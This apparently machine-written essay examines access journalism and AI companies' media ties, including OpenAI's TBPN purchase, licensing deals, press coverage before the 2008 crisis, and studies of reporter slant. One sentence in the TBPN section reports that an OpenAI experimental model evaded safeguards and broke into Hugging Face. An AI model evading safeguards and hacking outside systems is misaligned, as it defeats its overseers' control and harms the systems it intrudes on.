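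*OpenAI acquires technology talk show TBPN in surprise move* (Soni and Lamba, 2026) reports that OpenAI defended the deal in its newsletter by pointing out that large companies had long owned television networks, that Microsoft had helped create MSNBC, and that Bloomberg News belongs to a financial data company. Lehane also compared TBPN with the channels that sports teams run. The sports comparison seems closer, since TBPN's hosts will also help market their owner's products. Fans can enjoy a team's channel without expecting it to investigate the team, but they need to know who runs it.

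### Technology's own media

TBPN is one of a group of shows that people in the technology industry make for one another. Kyle Paoletta describes this group as insular in *Autonomous Agents*, a December 2026 feature in Columbia Journalism Review, and says that its members and outside journalists distrust each other. The shows include *All-In*, hosted by four venture capitalists, and a podcast from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, focuses on what the technology can do.

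As an example of the distrust, Paoletta describes what happened after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later, *All-In* released an episode that asked whether this was a "Doomer Psyop". One host, David Sacks, complained that the media were calling Coxon a whistleblower although he brought no new evidence. It is fair to ask any whistleblower for new evidence, but the hosts then speculated that Coxon was part of a plot to shape public opinion, and they offered no evidence for that in the passage Paoletta quotes.

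Coverage of OpenAI's troubles gives a rough idea of how much its ownership of TBPN matters. In July 2026, the company disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site that stores open-source AI. On TBPN, Hays said that fear creates an opportunity for "commercial solutions to the problem", a convenient view for OpenAI. But Patel, whose show isn't part of TBPN, was also less interested in the public alarm than in the technical details, and he compared how the AI agents organised themselves to the army Philip II of Macedon assembled.

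So a company doesn't have to own a show to get this sort of coverage, because the hosts may share the industry's outlook. The media strategist Elizabeth Spiers told Michigan Public that Coogan and Hays generally believe most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society. Investors who host podcasts have money at stake too. Paoletta also writes that TBPN's analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, but he relies on selected episodes and doesn't compare the show before and after the sale. A better test would measure how TBPN treated OpenAI and its rivals in the six months before the purchase and the six months after.

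The distrust also affects ordinary reporters. Some executives complain that the press is hostile and prefer to talk to hosts they like, and reporters who can't reach them then rely more on former employees and critics. Their stories may come out harsher, which reinforces the executives' belief that the press is hostile. This cycle weakens coverage even when no reporter softens a story to keep access. Levy's visits to Anthropic are one way out, provided the company invites people who might disagree with it.

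### Licensing deals and lawsuits

AI companies also pay publishers that they don't own. In a licensing deal, a publisher lets an AI company use its articles, often as sources for a chatbot's answers, and may get to use the company's technology in return. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) lists such deals. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, has one with Meta worth up to $50 million a year and another with OpenAI. Reach, which publishes Britain's *Mirror* and *Express*, signed a deal with Amazon that pays according to use. A publisher paid this way has a continuing financial interest in the AI product's success.

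Other publishers have gone to court. By June 2026, they had brought around a dozen legal claims against OpenAI since late 2023, led by the *New York Times*, and around six against Perplexity, an AI search company that CNN had just sued. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* sued OpenAI and then settled by signing a commercial agreement with it.

A deal could make an outlet kinder to its partner, and a lawsuit could make it harsher. Individual reporters can have these conflicts too. Levy sits on the council of the Authors Guild, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and he told the Columbia Journalism Review that he didn't vote on the lawsuit because he writes about those companies. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, which has licensed its content to an AI company, hosts the podcast *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* (Tani,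 2026) reports that the podcast has caused friction at the magazine. Outlets can also get money from other sources, such as the outside-funded reporting fellowships that Tani described earlier.

But Tobitt's list records who signed and who sued, and neither the list nor the sums involved can show whether any newsroom changed its coverage. An executive who negotiates a licence may never speak to the reporters who cover the licensee, and an editor worried that a deal looks compromising might even encourage tough stories. *Folha* would make a good test case. Someone could compare its articles about OpenAI during the lawsuit with those after the settlement, and use its articles about Google or Anthropic over the same months to check whether its view of AI in general had changed. Without a comparison like this, it is reasonable to suspect that licensing deals influence AI coverage, but it hasn't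 been shown.

### What advertising and bank loans did to coverage

Economists have made such comparisons in other industries. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Gurun and Butler (2012) measured media slant, the tilt of coverage for or against its subject, by counting negative financial words in the opening paragraphs of stories about companies. The stories ran between 2002 and 2006 in eight city newspapers, the *Wall Street Journal* and the Dow Jones newswire. The city papers used fewer negative words about companies with headquarters nearby than about companies elsewhere. Among local companies, those that spent more on local newspaper advertising received more positive coverage.

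This pattern could arise even if advertising had no influence, because a company that is doing well might buy more advertisements and also deserve kinder stories. Gurun and Butler therefore replaced each company's actual advertising with a prediction based on what the rest of its industry spent that year. With this method, the effect of local advertising more than tripled, and the effect of national advertising became negligible. The method works only if an industry's spending affects the tone of stories through advertising alone, which is open to doubt because a whole industry can have a good year. The researchers also had a separate test.

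In October 2003, Craigslist arrived in Pittsburgh and St. Louis and began competing with the local papers for classified advertisements, so the papers presumably needed their corporate advertisers more. Gurun and Butler found that the link between a company's local advertising and favourable coverage then became stronger. They found no good evidence that papers were just pleasing readers who worked for local companies, and mixed evidence on whether overworked reporters were copying press releases, which would make coverage friendlier without any conflict of interest.

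One of their examples shows how hard it can be to separate the influence of money from that of access. When St. Louis-based May Department Stores agreed to buy the Marshall Field's chain in 2004, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the price was well above analysts' highest forecast. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* left that out of its opening and quoted May's chief executive, who called it "a banner day" in an interview with the paper. The story may have been friendly because May was local, because it advertised, or because its chief executive spoke to the paper.

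In *Media Capture by Banks*, Durante, Fabiani and Peydró (2020) examined whether newspapers were more likely to report their own lenders' profits than those lenders' losses, compared with how they covered other banks. They identified the main lenders to 20 leading newspapers in France, Germany, Spain and Britain, and collected 10,508 articles about the quarterly results of 36 banks between 2009 and 2018.

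The study is persuasive because it compares coverage of profits with coverage of losses. A Madrid newspaper will probably borrow from a Spanish bank and also write more about Spanish banks, because its readers use them. Its readers' interest would increase coverage of good and bad quarters alike, so it wouldn't explain why the paper gives extra coverage to its lender's good quarters in particular.

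Durante and colleagues found that a newspaper was 10 percentage points more likely to cover a profit by its lender than one by another bank. They describe this as a 60% increase over the average chance for any other bank, which implies a rise from about 17% to 27%. Compared with other banks from the same country, which get more coverage, the increase was 25%, from about 40% to 50%. General-interest papers were more likely to skip the bad news. Financial papers could hardly ignore a large bank's results, but they varied the length and placement of the story. The bias was stronger in newspapers with heavy debts and for banks in a weaker financial position.

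The researchers also studied how 23 newspapers in seven countries covered the eurozone debt crisis in 2011 and 2012. Some papers had ties to banks that held a lot of debt from the troubled countries of southern Europe. For each standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of extra exposure to this debt among its linked banks, a newspaper was 17 percentage points less likely to blame banks for the crisis and 12.5 points less likely to support imposing losses on creditors. These results are less secure than the ones about profits, because papers in different countries had different readers and governments, which could also have affected their coverage.

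Both studies give good evidence that money can affect coverage, but they don't show that it matters more than access, because neither measured access. A company that advertises heavily may also give more interviews, and a bank that lends to a paper may know its editors well. AI companies also differ from the advertisers and banks in these studies. Gurun and Butler found almost no effect from national advertising, and national outlets do much of the reporting on frontier AI. A licensing fee also differs from a loan, since a lender can threaten a struggling paper's survival. The closest parallel would be a publisher with large debts that depends on one AI company's payments to get through the year.

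Money probably also affects how much access matters, since a newspaper short of money finds it harder to give up exclusives. Durante and colleagues found the most bias in the papers with the most debt. If the same is true of access, a poor newsroom would be more vulnerable to a company's threats over interviews as well as contracts.

### When a company can do without the press

Those who worry about access can reply that a company with its own media can be stricter about granting it. When Levy wanted to visit Microsoft in 1984, he called to say he was coming and met both Steve Ballmer and Bill Gates without a PR person in the room. Now, he told the Columbia Journalism Review, even a start-up with four employees may have a PR firm that wants to sit in on the interview. Zuckerberg "doesn't need us anymore," Levy said. He can get his message out by talking to podcasters who won't press him,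 one of whom asked where he went to college.

In 2025, Levy thought AI companies were more eager for journalists' attention because they wanted their stories told. A year later, Lehane told Gold and Stelter that TBPN's skills would help OpenAI as it built more of its own channels. If those channels make OpenAI more willing to cut reporters off, TBPN can affect what a newspaper reporter writes even if the reporter never watches it.

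Companies don't always find it easy to run their own media. In *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*, Futrelle recounts that Andreessen Horowitz courted reporters so successfully in its early years that the *New Yorker* ran a flattering profile of its co-founder Marc Andreessen in 2015. When reporters began to ask critical questions about the firm and one of its investments, it hired journalists to run its own media operation. In 2021 it launched an online magazine, Future, which lasted less than a year and a half. The historian Margaret O'Mara told Michigan Public that the show TBPN runs a similar risk, because audiences may take a show less seriously once it looks like publicity.

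That gives reporters some bargaining power. Levy thinks the unflattering parts of his Microsoft story made it more credible, and a company can't easily get that credibility from an outlet it owns. The pressure to soften coverage is probably strongest when a company still gives a few interviews. Reporters have little to lose by annoying Zuckerberg, who hardly talks to them, but a chief executive who gives one newspaper interview a year can make ten reporters careful at once.

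## Whether access explains the press's failure before 2008

Starkman drew his contrast between access and accountability reporting to explain how business reporters missed the causes of the 2008 financial crisis, though many of those reporters say they didn't miss them. This dispute is easier to check than most arguments about access journalism, because both sides can point to dated articles and the outcome is now known.

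The financial crisis began with subprime mortgages, which are home loans at high interest rates to people with poor credit. Lenders such as Ameriquest and Countrywide sold the loans to Wall Street banks, which combined thousands of them into securities to sell to investors. A lender that had already sold a loan had little reason to care whether the borrower could repay it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Ten years after the financial crisis, business journalism awaits its reckoning* (2018), banks issued some $2.1 trillion of securities backed by subprime loans between 2000 and 2007. Subprime loans grew from $200 billion in 2002 (6.9% of all mortgages) to $600 billion in 2006 (20%). House prices peaked in early 2006 and then fell, many borrowers couldn't keep up their payments, and more than 9 million Americans lost their homes. Before the crash, a reporter could have investigated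 how lenders treated borrowers or how much the banks stood to lose if the loans went bad, though the banks' losses were much harder to foresee.

### Nine news outlets, 2000 to 2007

The growth figures for subprime loans come from *Power Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2009), in which Starkman tried to find every significant warning that the leading business press had published. He searched from January 2000, to take in the whole housing bubble, to the end of June 2007, just after two Bear Stearns hedge funds had collapsed, when he considered it too late for a warning to be useful. He covered three business magazines (*Business Week*, *Forbes* and *Fortune*), the Bloomberg news service, two financial papers (the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*) and three general newspapers (the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *New York Times*).

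Starkman and two colleagues searched a news database for the names of lenders and banks with terms such as "predatory lending" and "securitization". They also asked the outlets to nominate their best work. The *Post* declined, and Starkman warns that the *New York Times* may be overrepresented because it was more diligent. He told Vora in *The Backstory* that they had read at least 2,000 stories.

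Their list had 730 entries. The *Journal* alone published about 220,000 stories in the same period, so even if all 730 had appeared there, they would have been one story in 300. The comparison is a little unfair because most of the 220,000 had nothing to do with mortgages. But the 730 include some flattering profiles and routine news that Starkman added for context, so the list had fewer than 730 real warnings.

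He found that the toughest stories ran between 2000 and 2003. In March 2000, Diana Henriques of the *New York Times*, working with Lowell Bergman and ABC News, connected the subprime lender First Alliance to Lehman Brothers and other Wall Street firms. The story quoted a 27-page sales manual that told loan officers to find a common bond with customers and get them laughing. In December 2001, the *Journal* reported that big lenders were persuading poor homeowners to give up interest-free loans from the charity Habitat for Humanity for much more expensive ones. In 2002, *Forbes* criticized the lender Household in a story headlined "Home Wrecker".

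From 2004 to 2006, when subprime lending grew fastest, the outlets mostly wrote for consumers and investors. They explained which mortgages were dangerous and asked whether house prices could keep rising. *Fortune* gave 4,539 words to that question in September 2004. Starkman calls these real warnings, but he found hardly any investigations of how a particular large lender did business, and none that confronted a Wall Street firm over its part in the lending. Stories about the banks tended to cover their earnings and their chief executives. In January 2004, for example, *Business Week* wrote about "Lehman's New Street Smarts".

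The study has weaknesses. Starkman sorted the stories by judgement and describes the change mostly through examples, without a yearly count of each kind. He had worked at two of the nine papers and began with a hunch that something had gone wrong. By 2009 he also knew which companies had mattered. But he published the list and invited readers to send in anything he had missed. An article from 2005 about Lehman's lending, for example, would refute his claim that the outlets neglected the subject that year.

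### The Ameriquest investigation

Starkman's main exception is the Los Angeles Times' *Workers Say Lender Ran ‘Boiler Rooms’* (2005), by Michael Hudson, an outside contributor from Roanoke, Virginia, and the staff writer Scott Reckard. *Workers Say Lender Ran ‘Boiler Rooms’* reported that employees of Ameriquest, then the country's largest subprime lender, had deceived borrowers and forged documents. It appeared on February 4, two days before Ameriquest sponsored the Super Bowl halftime show.

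Ameriquest's executives refused interviews and answered only some of Hudson and Reckard's written questions. The reporters relied instead on 32 former employees, who said in interviews or court documents that they had seen or taken part in improper practices, mostly in 2003 and 2004. One said she had walked in on colleagues using a brightly lit Coke machine to trace borrowers' signatures onto an unsigned form.

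Former employees can hold grudges, and eight of the 32 had made their claims in lawsuits. So the reporters looked for people who weren't suing, and found most of them through others who had worked in the same offices. They also quoted a former employee who said his branch followed the rules, and reported that several others said nobody had encouraged them to break the law.

They then compared these accounts with records. Between 2000 and 2004, the Federal Trade Commission received 466 complaints about Ameriquest and 51 about its competitor New Century. An industry analyst told the Orange County Business Journal (*Ameriquest's Growth Intact, Market Forces Could Be Real Test*) that New Century did about half as much business as Ameriquest, so size explains only part of the gap. It explains more of the gap in complaints to California's regulator, which received 134 about Ameriquest and 39 about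 New Century. At the request of the reporters' newspaper, a data company calculated that nearly one in nine of Ameriquest's 2004 loans replaced an Ameriquest loan less than two years old. Ameriquest had promised not to solicit customers for new loans that soon, and said that these borrowers had approached it. The newspaper also analysed 90,000 mortgages listed in securities filings and found that Ameriquest had accepted the borrower's own statement of income for nearly one in six of the loans sold to investors in 2004.

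The states were already investigating Ameriquest when the paper's first story ran, so the dates don't quite support Starkman's claim that its coverage, which continued through 2005, helped set off an investigation by many states. American Banker's *Under Scrutiny, Ameriquest Details Procedures*, from the summer of 2005, reports that Ameriquest had disclosed the investigation in a bond filing a year earlier and that few people had noticed. When the states announced a $325 million settlement in January 2006, the Washington State Office of the Attorney General said it followed a two-year investigation and a year of negotiations. The publicity may still have strengthened the states' position. Ameriquest denied the allegations but agreed to pay for an independent monitor. Its profit in 2004 alone was about four times the settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ameriquest Prepares to Settle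 States’ Probe*.

The coverage did little damage to Ameriquest's business in the months after it appeared. The analyst who compared the company with New Century said subprime borrowers were "not reading the stories or don't believe them". Between late February and mid-June, the extra interest investors demanded on one class of Ameriquest's bonds rose by 0.03 percentage points, the same as for subprime bonds in general.

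The bad publicity led Ameriquest to give reporters more access, whereas the access argument would predict less. A company under attack may decide that it needs reporters more than before. Only one Ameriquest executive had given interviews before the *Los Angeles Times* story. After that story, and after *American Banker* had publicised the states' investigation, several others agreed to explain the company's procedures to *American Banker*. They gave it figures that would have been hard to get elsewhere. For instance, loans based on a borrower's own statement of income had fallen to 11% of Ameriquest's retail lending, but had doubled since 2001 to more than a third at Argent, its wholesale arm.

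Hudson and Reckard showed that reporters could investigate a large lender without help from its executives. Two years later, when many borrowers were already losing their homes, Arnold (2007) also interviewed former employees for NPR in *Former Ameriquest Workers Tell of Deception*. But because Ameriquest had given so few interviews, the *Los Angeles Times* had little access to lose. We can't tell from this case what a reporter who spoke to Lehman's chief executive every quarter would have done with the same tip.

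### The defence that nobody listened

Roush, a business reporter turned journalism professor, argued in *Unheeded Warnings* (2009) that the press had done its job and that regulators and the public had ignored it. Henriques, who had written the First Alliance story, agreed and graded the print business press between B+ and A. The *Fortune* columnist Allan Sloan said reports of a housing bubble had appeared "millions of times".

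Roush had plenty of examples. From July 2000, the *Journal* ran front-page stories questioning Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that bought mortgages from lenders. In August 2005, it reported on its front page that lenders were selling more mortgages because investors wanted mortgage-backed securities. *Business Week* put "Nightmare Mortgages" on its cover in September 2006. Roush also cited a study of more than 260 cases of accounting fraud by Greg Miller, then at Harvard Business School. In nearly a third of them, the business press had identified the problem before the company or the Securities and Exchange Commission announced an investigation.

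Starkman replied that many of Roush's examples came too late, since an article from August 2007 couldn't have warned anyone about loans made in 2005. He also objected that the *Journal*'s pieces on risky mortgages usually ran at the front of a back section, which made them look unimportant. This objection is weaker, since Roush lists several that made the front page.

Starkman's best reply is that most of the stories weren't about the private lenders themselves. Most of Roush's examples from 2004 to 2006 deal with house prices, risky types of loan, or Fannie and Freddie, which Starkman says followed private lenders into subprime. A reader could have learned from them that an adjustable-rate mortgage was dangerous without learning that a particular lender's staff were forging signatures. Roush cites no investigation from those years into how Countrywide, New Century or Lehman made its loans.

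The difference matters because people respond differently to the two kinds of story. To act on a warning that prices may fall, readers have to give up a profitable investment because of a forecast, and Roush is probably right that few wanted to hear such warnings during a boom. An investigation of a named company gives officials someone to question. Henriques, for example, later exposed companies that sold overpriced loans to military families, and Congress held hearings and passed laws against the practice. But people kept borrowing from Ameriquest after the *Los Angeles Times* named it, so even the kind of story Starkman wanted didn't reach everyone who needed it.

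The *Journal*'s coverage of Fannie Mae counts against both the charge of timidity and the access argument. In 2001, Fannie's chief executive, Franklin Raines, summoned the paper's national editor, Marcus Brauchli, to complain that its articles were too critical. The *Journal* kept publishing them, and in 2004 it compared the company to Enron. A large newspaper could evidently annoy a powerful financial company for years and survive. Starkman's list of articles doesn't explain why the *Journal* didn't treat Lehman the same way.

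### What changed after 2003

Reporters needed interviews with bank executives in 2001 as much as in 2005, so access alone can't explain why the same outlets published tough investigations in the first period and so few in the second. Something else must have changed, or access must have become more valuable.

Starkman's own first answer, in the Columbia Journalism Review, was that "first and foremost" federal regulators gave up their responsibilities. Between 1999 and 2004, more than half the states had passed laws against predatory lending, and in 2002 Household agreed to pay $484 million and Citigroup $240 million to settle complaints about their lending. Cases like these give reporters documents to quote and officials who will explain them, and give editors a reason to run the story that week. Under the Bush administration, federal banking regulators instead fought the states over who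 could inspect the mortgage arms of national banks.

But Starkman also told Vora that this explanation was "speculative", and part of his evidence counts against it. State officials kept investigating lenders, including Ameriquest, and he says they tried to get the press's attention. A reporter who wanted an official source in 2005 could have called the office of Iowa's attorney general, who led the Ameriquest investigation. Even an inactive regulator can be useful to reporters. The Federal Trade Commission's complaint figures helped the *Los Angeles Times* years after the agency had dropped its own investigation of Ameriquest.

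Regulators also take leads from reporters. Tambini's *What is financial journalism for?* quotes the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission saying in 2006 that his agency relied on investigative journalism to uncover wrongdoing. If reporters and regulators each wait for the other to act, nobody may look at a company until it fails.

Weak regulation could also have made access matter more. In the simple model of softening, a reporter who risks losing 9 points of future access will publish a critical story worth 12 points but soften one worth 5. Suppose a story about a lender is worth 12 points when it might lead to a state settlement and 5 when officials are likely to ignore it. If regulators become less likely to act, the reporter switches from publishing the story to softening it, even though the company's threat hasn't changed. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured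 whether this happened, but the example shows why weak regulation and access may not be competing explanations.

A boom might also have raised the value of access. Starkman told ProMarket that a CNBC employee who knows the network most wants an interview with the head of Goldman Sachs will go and get one, and that this doesn't make the employee incompetent or ill-intentioned. He also cited the collapse of journalism's business model and the growth of the banks. In the interview with Vora, he held senior editors responsible, since reporters at large papers have surprisingly little say in what they cover. If so, a reporter willing to investigate Citigroup in 2005 could still have been assigned to cover its earnings.

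The best evidence that access explains the failure may be that some outsiders saw the problem. In 2003, Hudson investigated Citigroup's subprime business for *Southern Exposure*, a small magazine. *The great story* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2014) reports that the magazine interviewed more than 150 people. In 2004, an urban-affairs reporter at an alternative weekly in Pittsburgh explained how the market for mortgage securities encouraged reckless lending. The American Prospect's review of Starkman's book points out that these outlets had little money and faced the same weak regulators as everyone else, which makes budgets and deregulation look less important as explanations.

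Neither outlet depended on interviews with bank chiefs, which fits the access argument. But hundreds of other small outlets didn't depend on them either, and most presumably still missed the story. Being outside the banks' circle may have made it easier to see what was going on, but reporters still had to seek out borrowers. PBS (2009) gives a simpler explanation, that local reporters often spot misconduct first because they know the local companies.

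The American Prospect's review of the book favours groupthink as the explanation. Reporters who specialise in finance come to see bank executives as their social equals and adopt their view of what counts as news. The review gives an example from the book: during the 1990s, news stories switched from the term "predatory lending" to "subprime lending", which moved attention from the lender's conduct to the borrower's credit. A reporter could pick up that habit over years of friendly lunches with executives, but could also pick it up by reading other reporters, which has little to do with access.

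Hudson joined the *Journal* in 2006 but produced few investigations there like his earlier ones, which the review attributes partly to office politics. In June 2007, when the subprime market was already collapsing, the paper published his story about Lehman's lending, which drew on interviews with 25 former employees. Using the same methods, he got less of this work into a large business newspaper than he had into a regional magazine. One reporter's experience can't settle the cause, but it suggests looking at editors' priorities as well as reporters' fears.

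Access also explains less about the coverage of banks' exposure than about the coverage of how borrowers were treated. Gillian Tett, who ran the *Financial Times* team covering capital markets, told the Columbia Journalism Review that in 2005 she couldn't get prices for the securities and had to call brokers one at a time. An international banking regulator once called to ask where she got her data. Bethany McLean of *Fortune*, who had exposed problems at Enron with help from a short seller, says that no comparable source understood how mortgages could bring down every firm on Wall Street. *Did financial journalists spot the economic crisis?* (Roush, 2014) quotes *The Economist* as saying that reporters on these products relied mainly on the bankers who designed them and the agencies that rated them. Those reporters depended on insiders because they had few other sources, and more courage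 would not have made prices available.

Fully explaining the press's failure would still explain only a little of the crisis. Starkman put the press's share of responsibility "closer to zero than fifty" percent. Bankers, lenders and regulators had far more information and could have stopped the lending themselves.

### What academic studies found

In *Reporting the Global Financial Crisis*, Knowles, Phillips and Lidberg collected 1,207 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Sydney Morning Herald* about the recession of the early 1990s, the dot-com crash of 2000 and the crisis of 2007 and 2008. They covered the two years before each crisis became obvious and the 14 months after, and counted how many of the articles were published before that point. One researcher did all the coding.

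They report that the share of articles published beforehand fell from 60% to 20% to 8%, and conclude that the press gave less warning each time. But their separate figures for the three papers don't fit the 8% figure.

| Share of articles published before the crisis | Early 1990s | Dot-com crash | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 60.4% | 17.4% | 17.2% |
| *Guardian* | 26.3% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
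| *Sydney Morning Herald* | 72.3% | 36.1% | 17.6% |
| All three combined, as reported | 60% | 20% | 8% |

A combined share can't be 8% if every paper's share was above 13%, because it has to lie between the lowest and highest of its parts. On the separate figures, the *New York Times* hardly changed between the second crisis and the third, and the *Guardian* gave slightly more warning. The share also falls when a bigger crash produces more articles afterwards, even if the papers warned just as often. The search terms for the last crisis, such as "securitisation" and "housing bubble", could easily have missed a story like the one about Ameriquest.

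Knowles and colleagues also recorded the first two sources quoted in each article. Business people, analysts and public relations staff came up most often, and academics, charities and members of the public least. The researchers cite several scholars, including Paul Manning, who argue that financial reporters grew too close to their sources and became captured by them. openDemocracy's *News of the Financial Sector* uses the same charge to explain why the British press gave so little warning. The counts are consistent with capture, but they would also fit if reporters on deadline quoted whoever was easiest to reach, such as a bank's press office.

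Tambini interviewed journalists, editors, lawyers, regulators and public relations people in London and New York between November 2007 and July 2008. Some journalists thought their job was to inform investors, while others wanted to hold companies to account. Tambini suggests that reporters who see themselves as serving investors may be less effective watchdogs, and also cites speed, complexity and publicity departments as obstacles to scrutiny. Tambini treats access to sources as a privilege that public relations firms are taking away from journalists. On that view, reporters before the crisis may have had too little contact with the people who ran the banks, or too little contact that press officers hadn't arranged.

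For *Making Business News* (2017), Usher spent more than 700 hours in the *New York Times* newsroom in the first half of 2010, followed 32 journalists through their working days and interviewed 81. The study depended on the paper's willingness to let a critic in. On the day Goldman Sachs announced its annual results, a reporter arrived at 7:30 with a story already written and waited for the 8 a.m. figures to fill in. An editor asked him to frame it "without being too incredibly snarky". The journalists were often hostile to big companies, and they discussed with some relish how Monsanto treated farmers and how much bankers paid themselves. But they nearly always reacted to an event, such as a hearing or a bonus announcement.

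Usher concludes that reporters' daily routine leaves them too little time for watchdog work. This is a serious alternative to the access explanation, because a reporter who must update a market story all day can miss a fraud even if no company has any influence over them. But the evidence is from 2010, when the public was angry with bankers and criticising Goldman took no special courage. The same newsroom may have been more deferential in 2005.

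Interviews with journalists about their own past work are less informative. In Usher's 2013 study, *Ignored, uninterested, and the blame game*, reporters at the *Times*, the radio programme *Marketplace* and the website TheStreet distanced themselves from responsibility for what had happened. Reporters who had softened stories to please a bank would be unlikely to say so. According to Usher, *Bad News*, a 2011 collection of essays edited by Anya Schiffrin, blames time pressure, lack of knowledge and hype. Schiffrin also considers shrinking budgets. A former *Times* economics correspondent who contributed a chapter wrote in the Huffington Post that he didn't fully accept the book's charge of systemic failure.

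None of these studies compared reporters who had close access to a bank with similar reporters who didn't. They make it likely that access was one of several causes, but they can't show how large a part it played.

### From mortgage lenders to AI companies

Former employees are as useful to reporters covering AI as they were to Hudson and Reckard, and Hao and Farrow each interviewed more than a hundred people. But Ameriquest had more than 12,000 employees and nearly 300 branches, so workers who had never met could describe the same trick. Perhaps five people at an AI company know why it shortened a safety test. If one of them talks, a reporter will struggle to confirm the account, and the company can easily guess the source.

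Mortgages also leave many records outside the lender. Borrowers have their own copies and can sue, regulators count complaints, and Ameriquest had to disclose details of its loans because it sold them to investors. If an AI company runs a safety test badly, the only record may be on its own computers. A borrower whose signature was forged knows that something went wrong and can tell a reporter, but a model that could help a criminal may not have done so yet, so there may be no victim to interview.

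Claims about what a product can do are easier to check in AI than they were in finance. Tett couldn't find out what a mortgage security was worth, but a reporter who doubts that a chatbot can do someone's accounts can buy a month's subscription and test it.

The Wall Street banks are a closer parallel to AI companies on access than Ameriquest is, because they gave interviews and cooperated with profiles, and could stop doing so. But there were more of these banks than there are frontier AI companies, so a reporter who lost access to Lehman still had Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and several others. AI reporters also have many more critics to call than McLean could find before 2008, including researchers who have resigned and said publicly why.

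The public hears many general warnings about AI, as it did about house prices in 2005. Starkman's study suggests a separate count of stories that investigate what a named company did. Starkman knew what had gone wrong when he chose his companies and search terms, but anyone who tries this for AI will have to choose without that knowledge.

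## Whether closer ties to companies change what reporters write

Financial economists have compared what reporters who knew a company well wrote about it with what other reporters wrote. This is close to the comparison missing from the research on the 2008 crisis. The most careful of these studies is Xu's, published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2024, which examines news of takeovers.

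### The same takeover in two newspapers

Takeovers suit this kind of study because nobody knows on the first day whether one will pay off. The buyer's chief executive predicts savings and growth, sceptics disagree, and the reporter has a lot of freedom in weighing the two views. Xu collected articles about bids by American public companies between 1997 and 2016, keeping only each newspaper's first article on each bid after the official announcement. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* both covered 651 of the bids, which gives 651 pairs of articles.

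Xu measured the slant of each article by counting its negative words:

slant = negative words ÷ total words × 100

The list of negative words comes from a dictionary made for financial texts. Common ones include "loss", "failure", "unable" and "doubtful". In the average article, about 1.4% of words were negative, or seven in every 500.

Xu then checked whether the author had a tie to the buyer. The main kind of tie is a "working relationship", meaning the author had written at least two stories about the buyer in the previous 12 months. About 27% of the articles had an author with such a tie. Xu's example is Betsy McKay of the *Journal*, who covered PepsiCo's purchase of Quaker Oats in December 2000. She had already written more than ten stories about PepsiCo that year, featuring several interviews with its top executives.

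Xu compared the two articles about each deal instead of comparing all the tied reporters with all the others, because editors might assign the best deals to reporters who know the companies, and a good deal deserves kinder words. The price, the logic of the merger and the buyer's finances are the same for both articles, so they can't explain why one is gentler. Xu also adjusted for each newspaper's usual style and for the reporter's sex, experience, industry expertise and location.

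Slant was 0.514 percentage points lower when the reporter had a working relationship with the buyer. Relative to the average of 1.4%, that is about 37% fewer negative words, or between four and five in a 500-word article instead of seven. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.067, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gap was slightly larger when Xu compared reporters with their own usual tone, so it wasn't just that reporters with ties write more positively in general.

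| What Xu compared | Change in slant (percentage points) | As a share of average slant | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working relationship with the buyer | −0.514 | 37% | 1,302 |
| The same, against the reporter's usual tone | −0.553 | 40% | 880 |
| Same university as the chief executive | −0.277 | 20% | 1,302 |
| Reporter and chief executive follow each other on Twitter | −0.825 | 59% | 1,302 |
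| Working relationship, using job moves | −0.189 | 14% | 320 |
| The same, adjusting for the reporter's characteristics | −0.323 | 23% | 320 |

Xu avoids drawing strong conclusions from the university and Twitter figures because few articles involved either tie. Only about 2% had an author who shared a university with the chief executive, and fewer than 1% involved a Twitter tie.

Xu says a working relationship helps a company's coverage about as much as spending $200,000 a month on advertising in a national newspaper. The advertising figure comes from Gurun and Butler, and it is a poor basis for comparison because the effect of national advertising became negligible in their more careful test.

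A bigger problem is that a "working relationship" measures repeated coverage, not access. A reporter who wrote two hostile stories about a company that never returned their calls would count as having one. About 80% of the reporters with a working relationship had covered the company more than five times in the year, so few were near-strangers to it, and the results were similar when Xu required three, four or five earlier stories. But familiarity can change how someone writes without any exchange of favours. A reporter on their twelfth PepsiCo story may assume that readers remember the company's old troubles, while a general reporter looks them up and includes them.

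### When the familiar reporter leaves

Whatever creates a tie between a reporter and a company might also affect coverage. A reporter who already likes a company may choose to write about it often, and a company that outsiders find hard to understand may work harder at befriending reporters. Xu therefore looked for ties that ended for reasons unrelated to the takeover being covered. In a few cases, the only reporter who regularly covered a company left for a more senior job at another outlet, and within six months the company announced a takeover, so someone less familiar with the company wrote the story. Xu counted only promotions, because a reporter forced out for inaccurate work might have been unusually biased.

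This test requires companies that made more than one bid and had at least one tied reporter, which left 320 articles. Slant was lower by 0.189 points in the simpler version of the test and by 0.323 points after adjusting for the reporters' characteristics. Xu describes these results as close to the main estimate. They point the same way, but the two job-move estimates are only 37% and 64% as large as the −0.505 that the original method gives on the same articles. They also depend on just ten departures, so one or two unusual reporters could have shifted them a lot. The effect is probably real, but the reduction in negative words may be closer to 15% than to 37%.

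The test can't tell access apart from familiarity or friendship either, since a reporter who changes jobs takes all three along.

### Whether the kinder articles were right

An article with few negative words may simply be accurate. A reporter who has followed a company for years might see that a merger makes sense when a newcomer can't. Xu checked this by looking at the buyer's share price. If the less negative articles contained real information, any rise that followed them should have lasted.

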